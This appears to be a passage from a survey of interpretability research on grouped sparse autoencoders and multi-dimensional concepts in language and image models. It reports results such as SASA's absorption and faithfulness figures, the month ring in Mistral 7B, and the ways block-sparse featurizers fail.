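Other methods build the groups into the autoencoder. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that representing a concept of several dimensions with single directions takes very many of them when few features may be active. For example, if only one non-negative feature may be active for each point on a circle of radius 1, keeping the error below 0.1 takes 32 directions, and keeping it below 0.05 takes 63. Two directions reproduce every point exactly if they can be active together and take negative values.

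Their method, SASA, divides the features into groups and keeps the groups whose codes have the largest norms. It puts no sparsity penalty on the values inside a group. The version for GPT-2 has 4,096 groups of six dimensions, with 20 groups active per token. For each measure, the table compares its result, in per cent, with the best result from three standard autoencoders.

| | Best standard result | SASA |
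|---|---|---|
| Language-model performance preserved | 99.7 | 98.7 |
| Full absorption of first letters (lower is better) | 21.4 | 8.7 |
| Mean absorption in ten concept families (lower is better) | 46.4 | 23.9 |
| Identifying the member of a family, such as which weekday | 68.9 | 86.2 |
| Automated description score | 88.4 | 83.2 |

The comparison for identifying members is fair in size because it allows either one SASA group or up to six ordinary features. However, SASA is less faithful, with the loss in language-model performance rising from 0.3 to 1.3 per cent. The lower description score is harder to interpret because the test checks only whether a description predicts how strongly a group is active. It ignores which weekday or month the group represents, and capturing that information is the main reason for having groups.

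In Mistral 7B, one SASA group represents all twelve months in a ring. In prompts that called for a month name, removing the group's subspace from the activation lowered the probability of one from 86 to 41 per cent. Removing other groups had almost no effect. But a group can be too broad. One GPT-2 group responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions within it. A reader could label the group "time words", but would need a map of those regions to know what a particular value means.

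Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, apply the same principle to image models and call the groups blocks. Their selection rule depends only on the length of a block's code, which rotation does not change. The unit is therefore the subspace, and the choice of axes within it does not matter. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the length indicates how strongly the concept is present, and the position indicates where the input lies within the concept. For the circle of days, the length would show that a text mentions a weekday, and the angle would show which one.

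Subspaces may also be more stable than single features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) finds that features that change between training runs tend to lie in low-dimensional subspaces that recur across runs. Some of the disagreement between runs may therefore come from choosing different axes for the same subspace. However, these unstable features have little individual effect on the model and respond mainly to rare details of spelling or form, so the recurring subspaces may not represent concepts as clear as the days of the week.

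### Where blocks fail

Using blocks does not guarantee that each concept gets its own block. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) tested blocks on artificial data with 128 known concepts, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes. The best-matching block recovered 77 per cent of a concept's variation on average, compared with 36 per cent for the best-matching feature of an ordinary autoencoder. Grouping the ordinary autoencoder's features after training raised its figure to as much as 65 per cent.

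Training still split some curved concepts between two blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as concepts. A new selection rule, which makes overlapping blocks compete, raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77 to 90 per cent. In the opposite error, up to three one-dimensional concepts shared a three-dimensional block. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried to prevent this by offering blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but under every rule they tried, training failed to match the blocks to the right concepts. In real image models, they found most concepts spread over several blocks.

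### How common are multi-dimensional concepts?

Most concepts may still need only one direction. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable multi-dimensional features and say they don't know why. Their method may have missed some, others may have more than two dimensions or be hard to recognise, or there may not be many. A shortage of space doesn't force models to combine concepts either. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that, if few features are active at once, one layer can store exponentially more one-dimensional features than it has neurons, in a form that the next layer can easily read. The proof shows only that this is possible, so trained models may divide up their concepts differently.

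Bhalla and colleagues describe curved shapes as ubiquitous in language models, but they chose concepts with a natural scale or cycle, such as age and colour, so their results can't be used to estimate what share of all concepts is curved. For images, Fel and colleagues report that the concepts their blocks recover typically have two to four dimensions. This is the most direct estimate so far, but it may be too high if blocks combine separate concepts, as they did in the artificial data. Dalili and Mahdavi found a similar bias in a test with known answers. Groups that matched one-dimensional concepts had an effective dimension of 7.1, which fell only to 4.2 with a penalty designed to reduce it.

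Even if such concepts are common, a weaker form of decomposability is possible, in which each part to be explained can be a group of dimensions, such as a plane, instead of a single axis. "Day of the week, with the angle giving the day" explains the circle in one phrase and keeps the order of the days. But the groups need a limit, because treating all 768 dimensions of a GPT-2 activation as one group would satisfy the requirement without explaining anything. Engels and colleagues' definition provides a limit in principle, because under it a group can be split further if its parts are independent or mutually exclusive. Real activations meet these conditions only to a degree, so applying the definition requires a judgement about how much dependence is enough to keep a group together.
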